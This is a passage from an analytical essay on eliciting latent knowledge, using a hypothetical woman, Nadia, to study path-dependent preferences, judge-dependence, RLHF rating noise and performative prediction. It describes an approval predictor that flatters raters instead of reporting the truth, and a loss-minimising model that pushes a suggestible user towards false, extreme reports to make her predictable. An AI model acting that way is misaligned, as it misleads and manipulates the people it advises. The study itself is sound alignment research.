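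A rival model, from Baumgaertner and Lassiter's *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023), is more like Nadia's month because its agents meet cases one at a time. When an intuition about a case conflicts with an agent's principle, the method allows the agent to ignore the intuition, put the case off until later, change the principle, or change how strictly cases have to fit it. The agents tended to diverge, and could do so even when they shared intuitions, initial principles and ways of revising them. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agreement in real communities comes partly from members talking to each other. That wouldn't help Nadia much, because her answer already depends partly on whom she talks to and when.

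### Whether ARC needs a single answer

In the discussion of ARC's report, a critic argued that there is no single state of knowing all the facts. A person can be informed in different ways, and even in mildly interesting cases her judgment will depend on how she was informed. The critic said ARC seems to imagine that in every case that matters there is a judgment she would make if she knew the facts, so the main difficulty is getting the facts to her. The critic compared hoping to eliminate this dependence to asking for the "true" model of some axioms when several mathematical structures satisfy them equally well.

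The critic thought an AI shouldn't simply average over the ways of informing her. When people tend to settle on a few sensible answers, an average or the most common answer may be fine. In other cases, people care about how they process the information and would call a plain average biased. Sometimes people don't converge at all, and then an AI should notice that they are out of their depth and give their opinion little weight.

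Christiano replied that ARC asks only that the AI not give an *unambiguously* bad answer. If there is some way of revealing the facts after which a person would defensibly agree with the AI, the answer probably isn't unambiguously bad, and ARC can accept it. He asked for a concrete case in which people might judge either way but a wrong answer from the AI would be catastrophic. He granted that whether the diamond stayed in the room can be ambiguous, but regarded that as fairly different from ambiguity about how good an outcome is, which ELK leaves aside.

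The critic took the request for a case to mean one in which people would sometimes make catastrophic judgments, and thought such cases exist. Coming across them by chance might not be fatal, but a system that searches for plans people will accept could be pushed towards the limits of their judgment, where some way of presenting the facts would get them to agree to almost anything. Another participant defended ARC, saying it was putting off the problem of path dependence rather than denying it. ELK already fails in cases with little path dependence, like the stolen diamond, and researchers can work on those first.

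I think Christiano's reply succeeds for the diamond. If someone were told all the facts about the theft in any defensible way, she would not say that the diamond is still on its pedestal. But the same standard allows both answers for Nadia, since eighteen orders lead her to agree with "go" and six lead her to agree with "stay". So, at least when different routes lead to different answers about what a person would want, an approval predictor could flatter the rater by giving whichever answer the rater preferred, without ever being unambiguously wrong.

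Christiano and colleagues do have an idea that restricts this, which they developed to deal with subtle manipulation. Suppose someone watches an advertisement that affects her values in ways she doesn't understand. Beforehand, she could have watched any of many advertisements, and she had no strong preference between them. She would have been equally willing to leave a decision to the version of herself who had watched any one of them. So we should consult all the versions she would have trusted equally, rather than only the one who saw the advertisement that somebody picked for her.

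Suppose Nadia has a brother who wants her to stay, and he secretly arranges for the doctor to ring her in the first week. Everything the doctor tells her is true, so a reporter that checked for lies would find none, but the call makes it certain that she will decide to stay. If she had no preference about the order beforehand, we should consult all 24 later Nadias, so that the brother's trick no longer determines the answer. Eighteen of them want to go.

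This is an improvement, but it protects her only from influences that vary between the futures. Suppose a change in the atmosphere made everyone slightly more compliant. All the later Nadias would be affected, so their verdicts would shift in the same direction, and so would the average. If she knew about this effect, she could refuse to trust those futures, but the idea was meant to cover influences she doesn't understand.

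It also requires her to be indifferent between the futures. If she thinks that a decision like this *should* begin with her father, she won't regard the other eighteen orders as equally good, and the critic's point about how people want to process information applies again. Even an average free of manipulation still gives her a split of 18 to 6. That may be worth knowing (leaving aside for now how hearing it would affect her), but she has to either take the job or turn it down, and the split alone doesn't settle which.

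### Where the routes meet

Path dependence doesn't affect all of Nadia's wishes. Suppose the recruiter offers to ring her father and break the news, and she asks the model whether, on reflection, she would want that. She would want to tell him herself, whether she hears first from the doctor, the accountant or anyone else, and whether she decides to go or stay. So "She would not want the recruiter to ring him" is true on Lewis's account and determinately true on Stalnaker's, and its probability is 100 per cent.

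The symmetrical example from Beisbart and colleagues is similar. The agent's two possible end states differ on *s*₄ and *s*₆, but both contain *s*₅, because either principle implies it. A reporter that couldn't predict which principle the agent would adopt could still correctly report that the agent would accept *s*₅.

Even if everyone knew all the facts about the job, the answer would still depend on how Nadia feels about her father. This differs from the case of the closing hospital, which depended on a hidden fact about the world.

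The agreement has to extend beyond these 24 orders to other reasonable procedures, like the month with her future colleagues. We can exclude a procedure that keeps her up until three in the morning, because exhausted people think badly. But we need a reason other than the answer a procedure gives, or we could make the procedures agree on anything we liked. If every remaining procedure leads Nadia to want to tell her father herself, a reporter that outputs "you'd be glad to let the recruiter do it" is wrong, even if the rater approves.

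## Whether judges find out a wish or help to settle it

Suppose Nadia takes her month, hears from all four people, and says at the end that she wants to tell her father herself. She may have found out something that was already true of her, or her saying so, after proper thought, may be part of what makes it true. In the second case, the truth about what she wants is *judge-dependent*, meaning that suitable judges' verdicts help to determine it and don't just track it.

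The human simulator in the vault goes wrong by giving a judge's verdict instead of the fact. If somebody's verdict is part of the fact about Nadia's wish, giving a verdict can't be all that is wrong with the approval predictor.

Plato's *Euthyphro* contains the classic version of the problem. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious actions and no others. Socrates thinks the gods love these actions because they are pious, while Euthyphro thinks the actions are pious because the gods love them. They can't settle this by finding an action the gods have misjudged, since both think there are none. In the late 1980s the philosopher Crispin Wright devised a test for such cases, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* sets out step by step.

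### Wright's test

Wright starts with a schema:

If conditions *C* hold, then (*p* if and only if *S* judges that *p*).

For colour, *p* might be "this tomato is red" and *S* someone looking at it. *C* lists ordinary good conditions for seeing colours. The tomato is close and in plain view, the light is that of noon on a cloudy summer day, and *S* is attentive, has normal eyesight and understands the word "red".

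The conditions come first because of a problem that the philosopher Mark Johnston raised. For example, a red chameleon sitting in the dark on a green carpet would turn green if someone turned on the light to look. So it is false that the chameleon is red if and only if an observer would judge it red in good light, although nobody has misjudged its color. Wright's schema avoids this problem because it covers only cases where the light is already on.

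So far the schema is only a claim that truth and judgment match, which would also be true if good observers simply detected colour reliably. Wright therefore sets four requirements.

1. **A priori.** Anyone who understands the concept can know that the schema holds just by thinking about it, without checking how well judges do.
2. **Substantial.** *C* has to say something specific. "Whatever it takes to get the answer right" would make the schema true of anything, including diamonds.
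3. **Independent.** *C* must not take for granted any facts of the kind that the judgments are meant to determine.
4. **Extremal.** Nothing explains why the first three requirements hold better than the idea that the judgments determine the truth.

Pain shows why Wright needs the last condition. We can know a priori that someone who understands the word "pain" and judges that she is in pain is right. But this may be because people can't miss or mistake their own pains, not because their judgments create them.

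Wright thinks colour meets all four requirements. A colour-blind observer fails the conditions, so a tomato isn't just whatever colour anyone says it is. Tomatoes would still be red if everyone became colour-blind tomorrow, because the verdicts that count are those of normal observers as they actually are.

Shape does worse. To judge whether something is pear-shaped, you have to look at it from several sides. This takes time, so *C* must include the condition that the object keeps its shape meanwhile, which assumes that it already has one. Several observers could avoid this by looking from different sides at once. But we can also find out whether a table top is roughly square by measuring it, and we trust the measurements over how it looks. We know only from experience that careful looking tends to agree with measuring, so the schema for shape isn't a priori.

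The diamond's location is like shape. Even with clear footage, a viewer's verdict about where the diamond is can be wrong if someone has put a photo over the lens. We could add to *C* that there is no photo, but a thief could mislead the viewer in other ways. If we add that nothing is misleading the viewer, *C* becomes a "whatever it takes" condition. Someone who opens the vault and looks can also overrule the viewer of the footage.

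Wright also applied his test to intentions. Suppose Nadia judges that she intends to ring her father tonight. The natural conditions are that she knows what an intention is, is paying attention to the question, and isn't deceiving herself. The third condition is a problem because people can deceive themselves in endless ways, and excluding all those ways comes close to excluding error.

Wright deletes that condition and instead presumes that people are not deceiving themselves unless something suggests that they are. The schema is then no longer true in every case, but Wright thinks we are entitled to believe it of any particular person without first gathering evidence about her. He explains this by saying that people's judgments settle their intentions *defeasibly*, so a judgment stands unless the person's conduct overrides it. If Nadia says every evening that she intends to ring her father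 but never does, we stop taking her word for it.

### Three judges of one wish

Some wants are more like intentions than others. A craving for milk comes over people whatever they think about it. But when Nadia asks herself whether she wants to leave home for this job, she thinks about the pharmacy and her father, and doesn't search her mind for a craving. In answering the question she is partly making up her mind, so her want is closer to an intention.

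Suppose first that the hired rater reads Nadia's message attentively, understands it and has no stake in the answer. We still couldn't know a priori that Nadia would want the job on reflection if and only if this rater judged that she would. Even if raters were right about people nearly every time, we would have to discover that from evidence. Giving the rater all of Nadia's letters would improve the verdict but wouldn't change this. And if we require the rater to understand what really matters to Nadia, we assume the kind of fact the rater was meant to determine.

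Some philosophers think that facts about a person's mind depend on how an ideal interpreter would understand her, so a third party's verdict could help to settle them. But an ideal interpreter would know how Nadia speaks and acts throughout her life, while a rater sees one message, perhaps for a few minutes.

Even now, Nadia is in a different position from the raters. If she says she wants the recruiter to leave her father alone, that normally settles what she wants at present. Her judgment about what she *would* want on reflection has less authority, because it is partly a forecast and may be wrong. But when she says "whatever I hear, I won't leave him to cope alone", she is also making a commitment that may well affect how the month ends, whereas a rater who writes the same sentence about her commits nobody to anything.

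Nadia after reflection is the judge with the best claim to help settle what she wants. If she has completed a reflection procedure *R*, then she wants the job if and only if she judges that she does. We can describe *R* plainly as a month of conversations in a stated order with enough sleep, which is a substantial description that assumes nothing about her answer. Her verdict could still be wrong, for instance if she says she wants the job but keeps missing the recruiter's deadlines. Without such signs, her verdict plausibly is part of what makes it true that she wants the job.

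Nadia asked what she would want on reflection, so the fact that reflection may change what she wants is not a serious objection. It would be one only if she had asked what she wants now. Her question is like asking what colour a chameleon would be with the light on, when the light itself may change its colour.

If we treat the month as a way for Nadia to examine a wish she already has, her case becomes more like the pear. She considers the wish from one side after another, so we must assume that it stays the same for four weeks, and therefore that it already exists when she begins. We also can't have several copies of Nadia examine it from different sides at once.

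It is also hard to say what makes *R* the right procedure. Wright faced a similar problem when he applied his test to the moral judgment that a remark by Jones was culpably insensitive. An observer's verdict should count only if the observer is morally suitable, but whether someone is morally suitable is itself a moral question. So the conditions take moral facts for granted, and Wright concludes that moral qualities are like neither colour nor shape.

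The same thing happens if we say that Nadia must hear "everything that matters to her" or reflect "in the way she would really want to". So the test supports, at most, the claim that her verdict after a particular month helps to settle what she would want after that month. It gives her no reason to prefer the month that starts with the doctor.

### When the translator is a simulator

In the strongest version, what Nadia would want on reflection *just is* what she would judge that she wants after completing *R*. The direct translator then has to use the predictor's model of the world to work out what she would judge after *R*, which means simulating her. This makes the direct translator a human simulator, though the human it simulates is Nadia after *R*.

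We can write both reporters with one expression:

Verdict(*J*, *C*, *q*, *z*).

This is the answer judge *J* would give to question *q* in conditions *C*, as far as anyone could tell from the predictor's internal state *z*. Suppose the rater and Nadia are both excited about the offer today, and *R* is a month that starts with her father's doctor.

| Reporter | Judge *J* | Conditions *C* | Output |
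|---|---|---|---|
| Approval predictor | The rater | Has read one excited message | "Yes" |
| A reporter that agrees with Nadia | Nadia | Today, with the offer in front of her | "Yes" |
| Direct translator | Nadia | After *R* | "No" |

The vault example contrasted a fact with a judge, whereas this one contrasts different judges and the conditions in which they judge. Simulating the right judge would be fine here, but the approval predictor simulates the wrong one. The reporter in the second row predicts what the right person would say before she has reflected enough. Training a model to please the user instead of a hired rater would therefore correct the first error but could leave the second.

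We could also describe the direct translator in the vault case as simulating someone who has walked in and looked, and its answers would be the same. But this person says that the diamond has gone *because* it has gone. If a drug made her see diamonds everywhere, we would use the empty pedestal to correct her. When a verdict constitutes the wish, there is no separate fact to check the verdict against. Someone who thinks that Nadia got it wrong after *R* would have to appeal to another judge or to better conditions, such as a longer period of reflection for Nadia.

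Some answers are still better than others. If Nadia would say no after *R*, then "yes" is false, and a model might have worked that out. If it then gives the rater's verdict instead of hers, it fails her in much the same way as the vault's reporter fails its owners, except that here the latent knowledge is about how a person would respond.

The model also could not make "yes" true by first changing Nadia into someone who says yes to everything. An object's colour depends on the verdicts of observers as they actually are, and we can likewise require that Nadia begin the month as she was when she asked.

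The claim that the translator and the simulator are identical is only as strong as the assumption behind it. If Wright is right that conduct can override a person's judgment of her own mind, the translator must simulate what Nadia would sincerely conclude and also work out whether her conduct would bear that conclusion out. If she is deceiving herself, a perfect simulation of her verdict would reproduce the deception.

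### Desires, verdicts and a threatened circle

David Lewis defended a related theory in which the decisive response is a desire. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 2009, first published in 1989) proposes that values are whatever things of the right kind we would tend to value under ideal conditions. The theory then has to specify, among other things, what valuing is, which conditions are ideal, and who "we" are. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, and conditions are ideal when we imagine it as fully as possible. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes he didn't crave it desires the cigarette without valuing it.

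Lewis was defining values in general, but we can put Nadia in the place of "we". Living near her father is then a value for her if she would want to want it once she had vividly imagined both lives. What she would *say* now matters less. After a month of honest thought, she might still say she wants to be the sort of person who puts work first, because she likes to think of herself that way, even though she has no such desire. A reporter that simulated her testimony would get this wrong. The translator has to predict the desire itself, which may be harder because nobody ever hears her state it.

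Paul Boghossian objects that Wright's approach is circular. The course notes *Wright on rule-following, response-dependence, and self-knowledge* (2004) quote his argument. A judgment has a content, meaning that it is about something in particular. Nadia's judgment that she wants the job is about the job. If facts about the contents of mental states consist in people's judgments about those contents, then the content of Nadia's judgment must consist in a further judgment, which also has a content, and so on. The theory therefore presupposes some of the facts about content that it was supposed to explain.

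This is a good objection to the claim that *all* facts about the mind depend on judgments. According to the notes, it applies most clearly to belief, and extending it to other states takes a further argument (though it would be odd if belief were the only exception). Nadia's case requires only that some of her wishes depend partly on her judgments, and those judgments can themselves be ordinary psychological facts. But judge-dependence then has to stop somewhere. Even if a reporter's task is to give Nadia's reflective verdict, there must be a fact about what that verdict would be that doesn't depend on another judge.

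The same notes discuss a different objection, from Johnston. "Nadia thinks she wants the job because she does want it" sounds like a good explanation. But if we replace "she does want it" with what the judge-dependent view treats as equivalent, we get "Nadia thinks she wants the job because she is attentive, understands the question and thinks she wants the job", which explains nothing. Johnston concludes that the view must be wrong about any concept that figures in such explanations. His argument assumes that if two claims are equivalent a priori, one can replace the other after the word "because", and a defender of Wright can reject that assumption.

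If you side with Johnston, the natural alternative is that preferences are psychological facts that people can misreport. Preferences cause people to say and do things, and what people say about their preferences is evidence of them, like a thermometer reading. Nadia's verdict after a month would be excellent evidence, but giving it would not make it true. ELK would then apply to her present wishes much as it does to the diamond.

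The two views agree in many cases. If Nadia says she is keen but her letters are full of dread, both views imply that she may be wrong. The views differ when her letters, her conduct and everything else about her fit either answer. On Wright's view, she can then settle the matter by making up her mind, whereas on the rival view there may still be a hidden fact that she could get wrong. A third, more extreme position is that people never have a preference until someone asks for one, so they have nothing to be wrong about. Psychologists and economists have evidence relevant to both extremes.

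### Preferences that people make up as they answer

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported *preference reversals* in 1971. In a typical pair of bets from this research, one gives you a 35-in-36 chance of winning $4 and the other an 11-in-36 chance of winning $16, and you lose a small sum if you don't win. The two bets pay almost the same on average. Many people choose the first bet, but when asked to name a price for each, they put a higher price on the second.

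Most of the reversals go the same way. If people had one ranking in their heads and occasionally misread it, we would expect reversals in both directions. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amount of money, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. Something similar could happen to Nadia. She might say no when asked whether she would go, because she thinks of her father. If she were asked how much extra pay it would take, she might think about money and name a sum smaller than the one on offer.

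Such findings matter for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that researchers have worked hard on combining these ratings without first asking whether the ratings reflect preferences at all.

They searched a dataset called PRISM for cases where the same person had rated exactly the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 and sorted them into four groups.

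| What lay behind the inconsistent scores | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No attitude to report | 25 (57%) | A reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
| A preference constructed on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| A fault in the measurement | 4 (9%) | An answer that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | An answer agreeing that insurrection leaders can't be good people got 63 and 85 |

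The percentages cover only scores the researchers had already identified as inconsistent, so they don't show that 57 per cent of all ratings are empty. Separating the first two groups also requires judging whether an answer gives people any plausible basis for a preference. "Hi there! How can I help you today?" gives them little, but the answer about Kanye could strike the same person as balanced one day and evasive another.

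Ghafouri and colleagues treat a constructed preference as partial information about which considerations matter to someone, even if the balance between them shifts. In their example, a person chooses A over B in 75 per cent of contexts. This can count as a weak preference for A, and it can be reasonable to train a model on it. Nadia's eighteen orders out of 24 are also 75 per cent. But they say a model shouldn't learn to copy variation that depends on the wording of a question or the order of the options.

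They also found that the inconsistencies don't simply cancel out. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. The more consistent raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. One rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two near-identical requests for help disabling a reactor's safety systems.

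All this applies more to the hired rater than to Nadia. People rating a chatbot's greeting have little reason to hold a view on it, whereas she has cared about her father all her life. So the approval predictor simulates the wrong judge, and that judge may also have no settled verdict to simulate. Ghafouri and colleagues offer some useful signs that a preference is genuine: it is stable over time, stays the same when the question is reworded, predicts what the person does and fits their related attitudes. Nadia's wish to tell her father herself would probably show all of these signs, but her wish for the job might not.

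### Choices that people take back

People sometimes say they have recognised one of their own choices as a mistake. It is hard to see how they could do so if they only ever made up their preferences on the spot. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, wrote in 1954 that he had corrected an error by reversing one of his own preferences. He accepted that preferences are subjective and so can't be mistaken in one sense, but thought they could be in a subtler sense.

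Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested for this subtler sense with 110 people, mostly undergraduates. The participants first saw six rules from decision theory and were asked, for each one, whether they wanted it used to make choices for them. One rule is that if you pick A from A, B and C, you should also pick A from just A and B. Another, transitivity, is that if you choose A over B and B over C, you should choose A over C. The participants knew that their decisions could affect their pay.

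They then chose between lotteries that the researchers had selected to tempt them into breaking the rules. Suppose you pick a 20 per cent chance of $10 over a 40 per cent chance of $6 and a 20 per cent chance of $7. Later, when the $7 lottery is no longer offered, you pick the 40 per cent chance of $6. You have broken the first rule by switching, since the missing lottery was plainly worse than the one you had first picked.

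Finally, the researchers showed people each conflict between a rule they had wanted and the choices they had made. People could change their choices, give up the rule, do both, or change nothing. The researchers had also included the opposite of each rule, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose C over A", to check that people weren't just agreeing with whatever an experimenter showed them.

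People wanted the standard rules about 85 per cent of the time and their opposites about 10 per cent. Wanting a rule didn't make them any less likely to break it. When they had broken a rule they wanted, they dealt with the conflict as follows.

| | Standard rules (468 conflicts) | Opposite rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Gave up the rule | 13% | 35% |
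| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 33% |
| Something else | 3% | 11% |

So in nearly half the cases where people's choices conflicted with a standard rule, they revised those choices to fit a principle they had accepted before choosing, and nobody had to tell them which option they really preferred. This is hard to explain if every answer creates a new preference, with no earlier commitments to violate.

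Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a shorter version online with 500 people, which focused on a rule called independence and its opposite. Under independence, if you prefer lottery A to lottery B, you should still prefer A when each is mixed in the same way with a third lottery. People changed their choices to fit this rule in 31 per cent of conflicts, and did so just as often for the opposite rule, so some of them may have been deferring to a rule without seeing an error. One participant said the inconsistent choices had been the hardest ones, and that they had switched them all to what the rule would pick. This participant may have been correcting mistakes, or may have been using the rule to make up their mind.

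A replication narrows the result further. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people on the rule about removing an option. They confirmed that people want to follow the standard rules, but found evidence that people see violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules, that one and transitivity. They suggest that people may not recognise when they have broken the more complicated rules, even after someone points it out. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a handful of experiments have tried to distinguish mistakes from intentional violations, and the main methods all involve some teaching of the rules. Teaching can help people see their errors, but it may also make them want to follow the rules they were taught.

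Choosing between lotteries is also very different from Nadia's decision about her father. Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Claude.ai conversations includes decisions more like hers. Some users sent personal messages that the assistant had drafted, then came back and said they regretted it, using phrases like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The researchers found signs that people had acted against their own values in about 18 of every 100,000 conversations. They regard this as a lower bound, because someone who regrets a message may never return to say so.

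Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to weaken their control. But those ratings come from feedback that users chose to submit, while the estimate for regretted actions comes from a random sample of conversations, so they don't show that the same people approved at the time and regretted it later.

Even so, the regret is informative. Someone who wishes she had listened to her intuition is reporting that part of her disagreed when she sent the message. If she is right, she already had a view that the assistant could get wrong. But people may reconstruct an earlier doubt after things have gone badly, and in experiments on "choice blindness" some have even defended choices they never made. Sharma and colleagues also detected no cases in which the assistant had actually distorted someone's *value judgments*, as opposed to their beliefs or actions. Such cases may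 be rare, or people whose values have shifted may have no reason to complain.

People probably bring real but incomplete attitudes to a question, and answering it fills in some of what is missing. Changing the form of a question regularly reverses people's preferences, which shouldn't happen so often if those preferences were complete and people merely read them off. But people also revise choices to fit a rule they had already accepted, or say that a message they sent wasn't really theirs. They would have less reason to do either if they had no preferences until they answered.

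For Nadia, this splits the reporter's task in two. Her dread of being far away when her father falls ill exists before anyone asks about it, so a reporter that left it out to please the rater would be making an ordinary factual error. How much that dread should count against work she would be proud of may be partly for her to decide. On that part, the reporter can only predict a judge's verdict, and it has to simulate Nadia after *R*, because neither the rater nor today's excited Nadia can decide that for her.

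## When hearing the report changes the wish

Telling a guard whether the diamond is in the vault doesn't move the diamond, but telling Nadia what she would want may change what she wants. If a model that has read two years of her letters tells her that she would want the job after a month's thought, she may spend that month looking at flats abroad instead of looking for reasons to stay. Her verdict already depended on what she heard first, and she would now hear the model's report before she heard from the doctor, the head of the pharmacy, the accountant or the friend.

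A *fixed point* is a report that is still true after the person it describes has heard it. Let *x* be the reported strength of Nadia's wish for the job, from 0 (she doesn't want it at all) to 1 (she wants it wholeheartedly). Let *p*(*x*) be the actual strength of her wish at the end of the month if she hears that report at the beginning. The report is true if *x* = *p*(*x*).

### Four ways to take a report

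The number of true reports depends on how Nadia reacts. The functions below are only illustrations, since nobody has measured such a function for a real person.

| How Nadia reacts | *p*(*x*) | Told 0 | Told 0.5 | Told 1 | True reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the report | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Gives it some weight | 0.3 + 0.4*x* | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Exaggerates it | 3*x*² − 2*x*³ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0, 0.5 and 1 |
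| Does the opposite of any yes or no | 1 after "no", 0 after "yes" | 1 | – | 0 | None |

If Nadia ignores the report, it doesn't change her wish, just as a report about the diamond doesn't change where the diamond is. For the diamond, *p* is 1 if it is in the vault and 0 if it isn't, whatever anyone hears. The model can work out the truth first and then report it, which is what people normally mean when they ask for an honest answer.

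If she gives the report some weight, so that hearing a report of *x* leaves her wish at 0.3 + 0.4*x* at the end of the month, the report is true at that point only if *x* = 0.3 + 0.4*x*, which gives *x* = 0.5. Suppose her wish would have reached 0.4 if she had never asked. A report of 0.4 correctly describes the wish she would have had, but after hearing it she ends the month at 0.46.

A model could find this value by trial and error if it advised many people who react the same way. It tells the first group 0, finds them at 0.3 a month later, tells the next group 0.3, and so on. The first four results are 0.3, 0.42, 0.468 and 0.487, and later results get even closer to 0.5.

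The Nadia who exaggerates is harder to advise. If she hears 0.2, she drops to about 0.1, and if she hears 0.8, she rises to about 0.9. The equation *x* = 3*x*² − 2*x*³ rearranges to *x*(1 − *x*)(1 − 2*x*) = 0, so three reports would be true once she heard them: 0 (she doesn't want the job), 0.5 (she is torn) and 1 (she wants it wholeheartedly).

Only the outer two fixed points, 0 and 1, are stable. Trial and error starting from a report of 0.4 gives 0.35, 0.28, 0.20 and so on down to 0, while starting from 0.6 gives 0.65, 0.72, 0.80 and so on up to 1. So the model's first guess about these people would determine what later turned out to be true of them.

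This weakens the contrast between the two reporters. Suppose the rater likes enthusiasm. The approval predictor reports 1, Nadia believes it, and a month later she wants the job wholeheartedly. The report pleased the rater and was true. A direct translator designed only to report the truth could also have reported 1, or it could have reported 0. In the vault, a reporter that pleases a fooled labeller by saying the diamond is safe is wrong once the thief has it, because the report doesn't change where the diamond is.

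The contrarian resents a machine telling her what she wants. She decides to stay if told she wants to go, and to go if told she doesn't, so either report is false once she has heard it. A graded report, giving the probability *x* that she wants to go, might help. If hearing it changed that probability to *p*(*x*) = 1 − *x*, a report of 0.5 would still be accurate after she heard it. But if she always decides to stay when *x* is above 0.5 and to go otherwise, no value of *x* is accurate. The model could instead tell her that she will do the opposite of whatever it predicts, but she may react to that report too.

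### Polls and bank runs

Every smooth function in the table has at least one true report, which is a point where the graph of *p* meets the diagonal line *p*(*x*) = *x*. At the left edge, *x* is 0 and *p* can't be lower than 0, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. At the right edge, *x* is 1 and *p* can't be higher than 1, so the curve ends on or below it. A curve without breaks must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. The contrarian's reaction has no true report because its curve jumps from above the diagonal to below it.

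The argument guarantees at least one report that matches what the person wants after hearing it, but there may be many. All of them would be true, so accuracy alone gives a model no basis for choosing among them.

Economists worked this out for public forecasts in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani asked whether a public prediction could still be correct if the people it concerned believed it and acted on it. Herbert Simon asked the same about election forecasts that year. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the argument about the curve to many quantities at once.

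Some voters seem to move towards the party leading in the polls (the bandwagon effect), and others towards the party that is behind (the underdog effect). In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues connect the bandwagon effect with quick, heuristic thinking and the underdog effect with a concern for fairness. The underdog effect makes the contrarian Nadia more plausible, although her motive is different.

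The guarantee suits an electorate better than it suits Nadia. When one voter among millions changes her mind, the result barely moves, so the electorate's reaction is close enough to a smooth curve. Nadia will either take the job or turn it down. The strength of her wish may vary smoothly with what she hears, but she asked for a yes or a no, and the guarantee fails for yes-or-no answers. It can also fail for large groups. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction rests on a very narrow class of data.

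A recent result looks more optimistic. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that one can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence people. This holds even for contrarians, because "accurately" here means that limited computation couldn't distinguish the predictions from the real outcomes, and predictions about a crowd can meet that standard without being right about its members. Imagine a thousand contrarians who want to go if they hear a number below 0.5 and want to stay if they hear a number above it. Tell a random half of them 0.49 and the other half 0.51. About 500 will want to go, which fits the average report almost perfectly, but each person will want the option her report rated less likely. The paper also raises the question of whether predictions that meet the standard are really valuable, and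 these wouldn't be valuable to Nadia, who wants to know about herself.

Facts about the outside world can depend on reports too. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton used a bank run to explain what he called a self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose a sound bank keeps enough cash to pay a fifth of its depositors on any one day. If all the depositors believe a forecast that the bank will fail by Friday, each has a reason to withdraw their money before the others do, and the bank fails. If they believe a forecast that it will survive, few of them withdraw and it stays open. A prediction about the diamond can also affect the outcome. Guards who hear "it will still be there tomorrow" could go home early and let a thief in, although hearing "it is there now" has no effect on where it is now.

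So the distinction between facts and wishes doesn't explain how the vault differs from Nadia's question, because hearing a report can change some facts and leave some wishes unchanged. For example, Nadia would still want to tell her father herself even if the model reported that she'd be happy to leave it to the recruiter.

When several reports would be true, the bank and Nadia cases differ in how we can choose between them. Almost everybody wants the bank to survive, so a forecaster has a good reason to publish the calm forecast, or to say nothing, even though accuracy doesn't favour either. With Nadia, asking which outcome she wants doesn't settle which report to give, because she ends up wanting to go if she hears 1 and to stay if she hears 0. We could instead use the wish she would have had without any report, but that is a further decision about what the question means, and it doesn't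 follow from the demand for a true answer.

### When the true report scores worst

A version of this problem arises in machine learning, where Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. Developers usually notice only that the data no longer fit the model, so they retrain it. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when repeated retraining converges on a stable model.

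Let *L*(*θ*, *φ*) be the average loss (the penalty for errors) of model *φ* on the data that arise while people are using model *θ*. Then *θ* is *performatively stable* if *L*(*θ*, *θ*) ≤ *L*(*θ*, *φ*) for every other model *φ*, meaning that no other model has a lower loss on the data that arise under *θ*. It is *performatively optimal* if *L*(*θ*, *θ*) ≤ *L*(*φ*, *φ*) for every other *φ*, meaning that no other model would have a lower loss on the data that arise from its own use. The stable and optimal models can differ.

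To see why, read *x* now as the reported probability that Nadia will want the job at the end of the month, and *p*(*x*) as the real probability once she has heard the report. We score the report by the squared difference between *x* and what happens, with 1 for wanting the job and 0 for not wanting it. If we write *p* for *p*(*x*), the expected loss is

(*x* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first part penalizes a forecaster for being wrong about Nadia. The second penalizes it for her being hard to predict, and is largest when she is evenly torn. A forecaster can normally reduce only the first part, but a model whose reports affect Nadia can also reduce the second by making her more decided.

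A Nadia slightly more suggestible than the one who gives the report some weight might have the reaction *p*(*x*) = 0.2 + 0.6*x*. For both, 0.5 is the only true report.

| Report | Expected loss if *p*(*x*) = 0.3 + 0.4*x* | Expected loss if *p*(*x*) = 0.2 + 0.6*x* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 (true) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Of all possible reports, the true one scores best for the less suggestible Nadia and worst for the more suggestible one. A model that learned to minimise this loss would tell the more suggestible Nadia either that she is certain to want the job or that she is certain not to. Both reports would be false, because her probability of wanting it after hearing them would be 80 and 20 per cent respectively, but either would make her easier to predict.

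Trial and error would still lead to 0.5 for this second Nadia, so retraining can settle on the report with the worst score. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a similar example. If the data in that example are sensitive enough to predictions, within a certain range, methods for finding stable models converge on a model with the *highest* loss, when each model is scored on the data that its own predictions produce. The paper adds that many real cases of performative prediction are, like this example, partly self-fulfilling.

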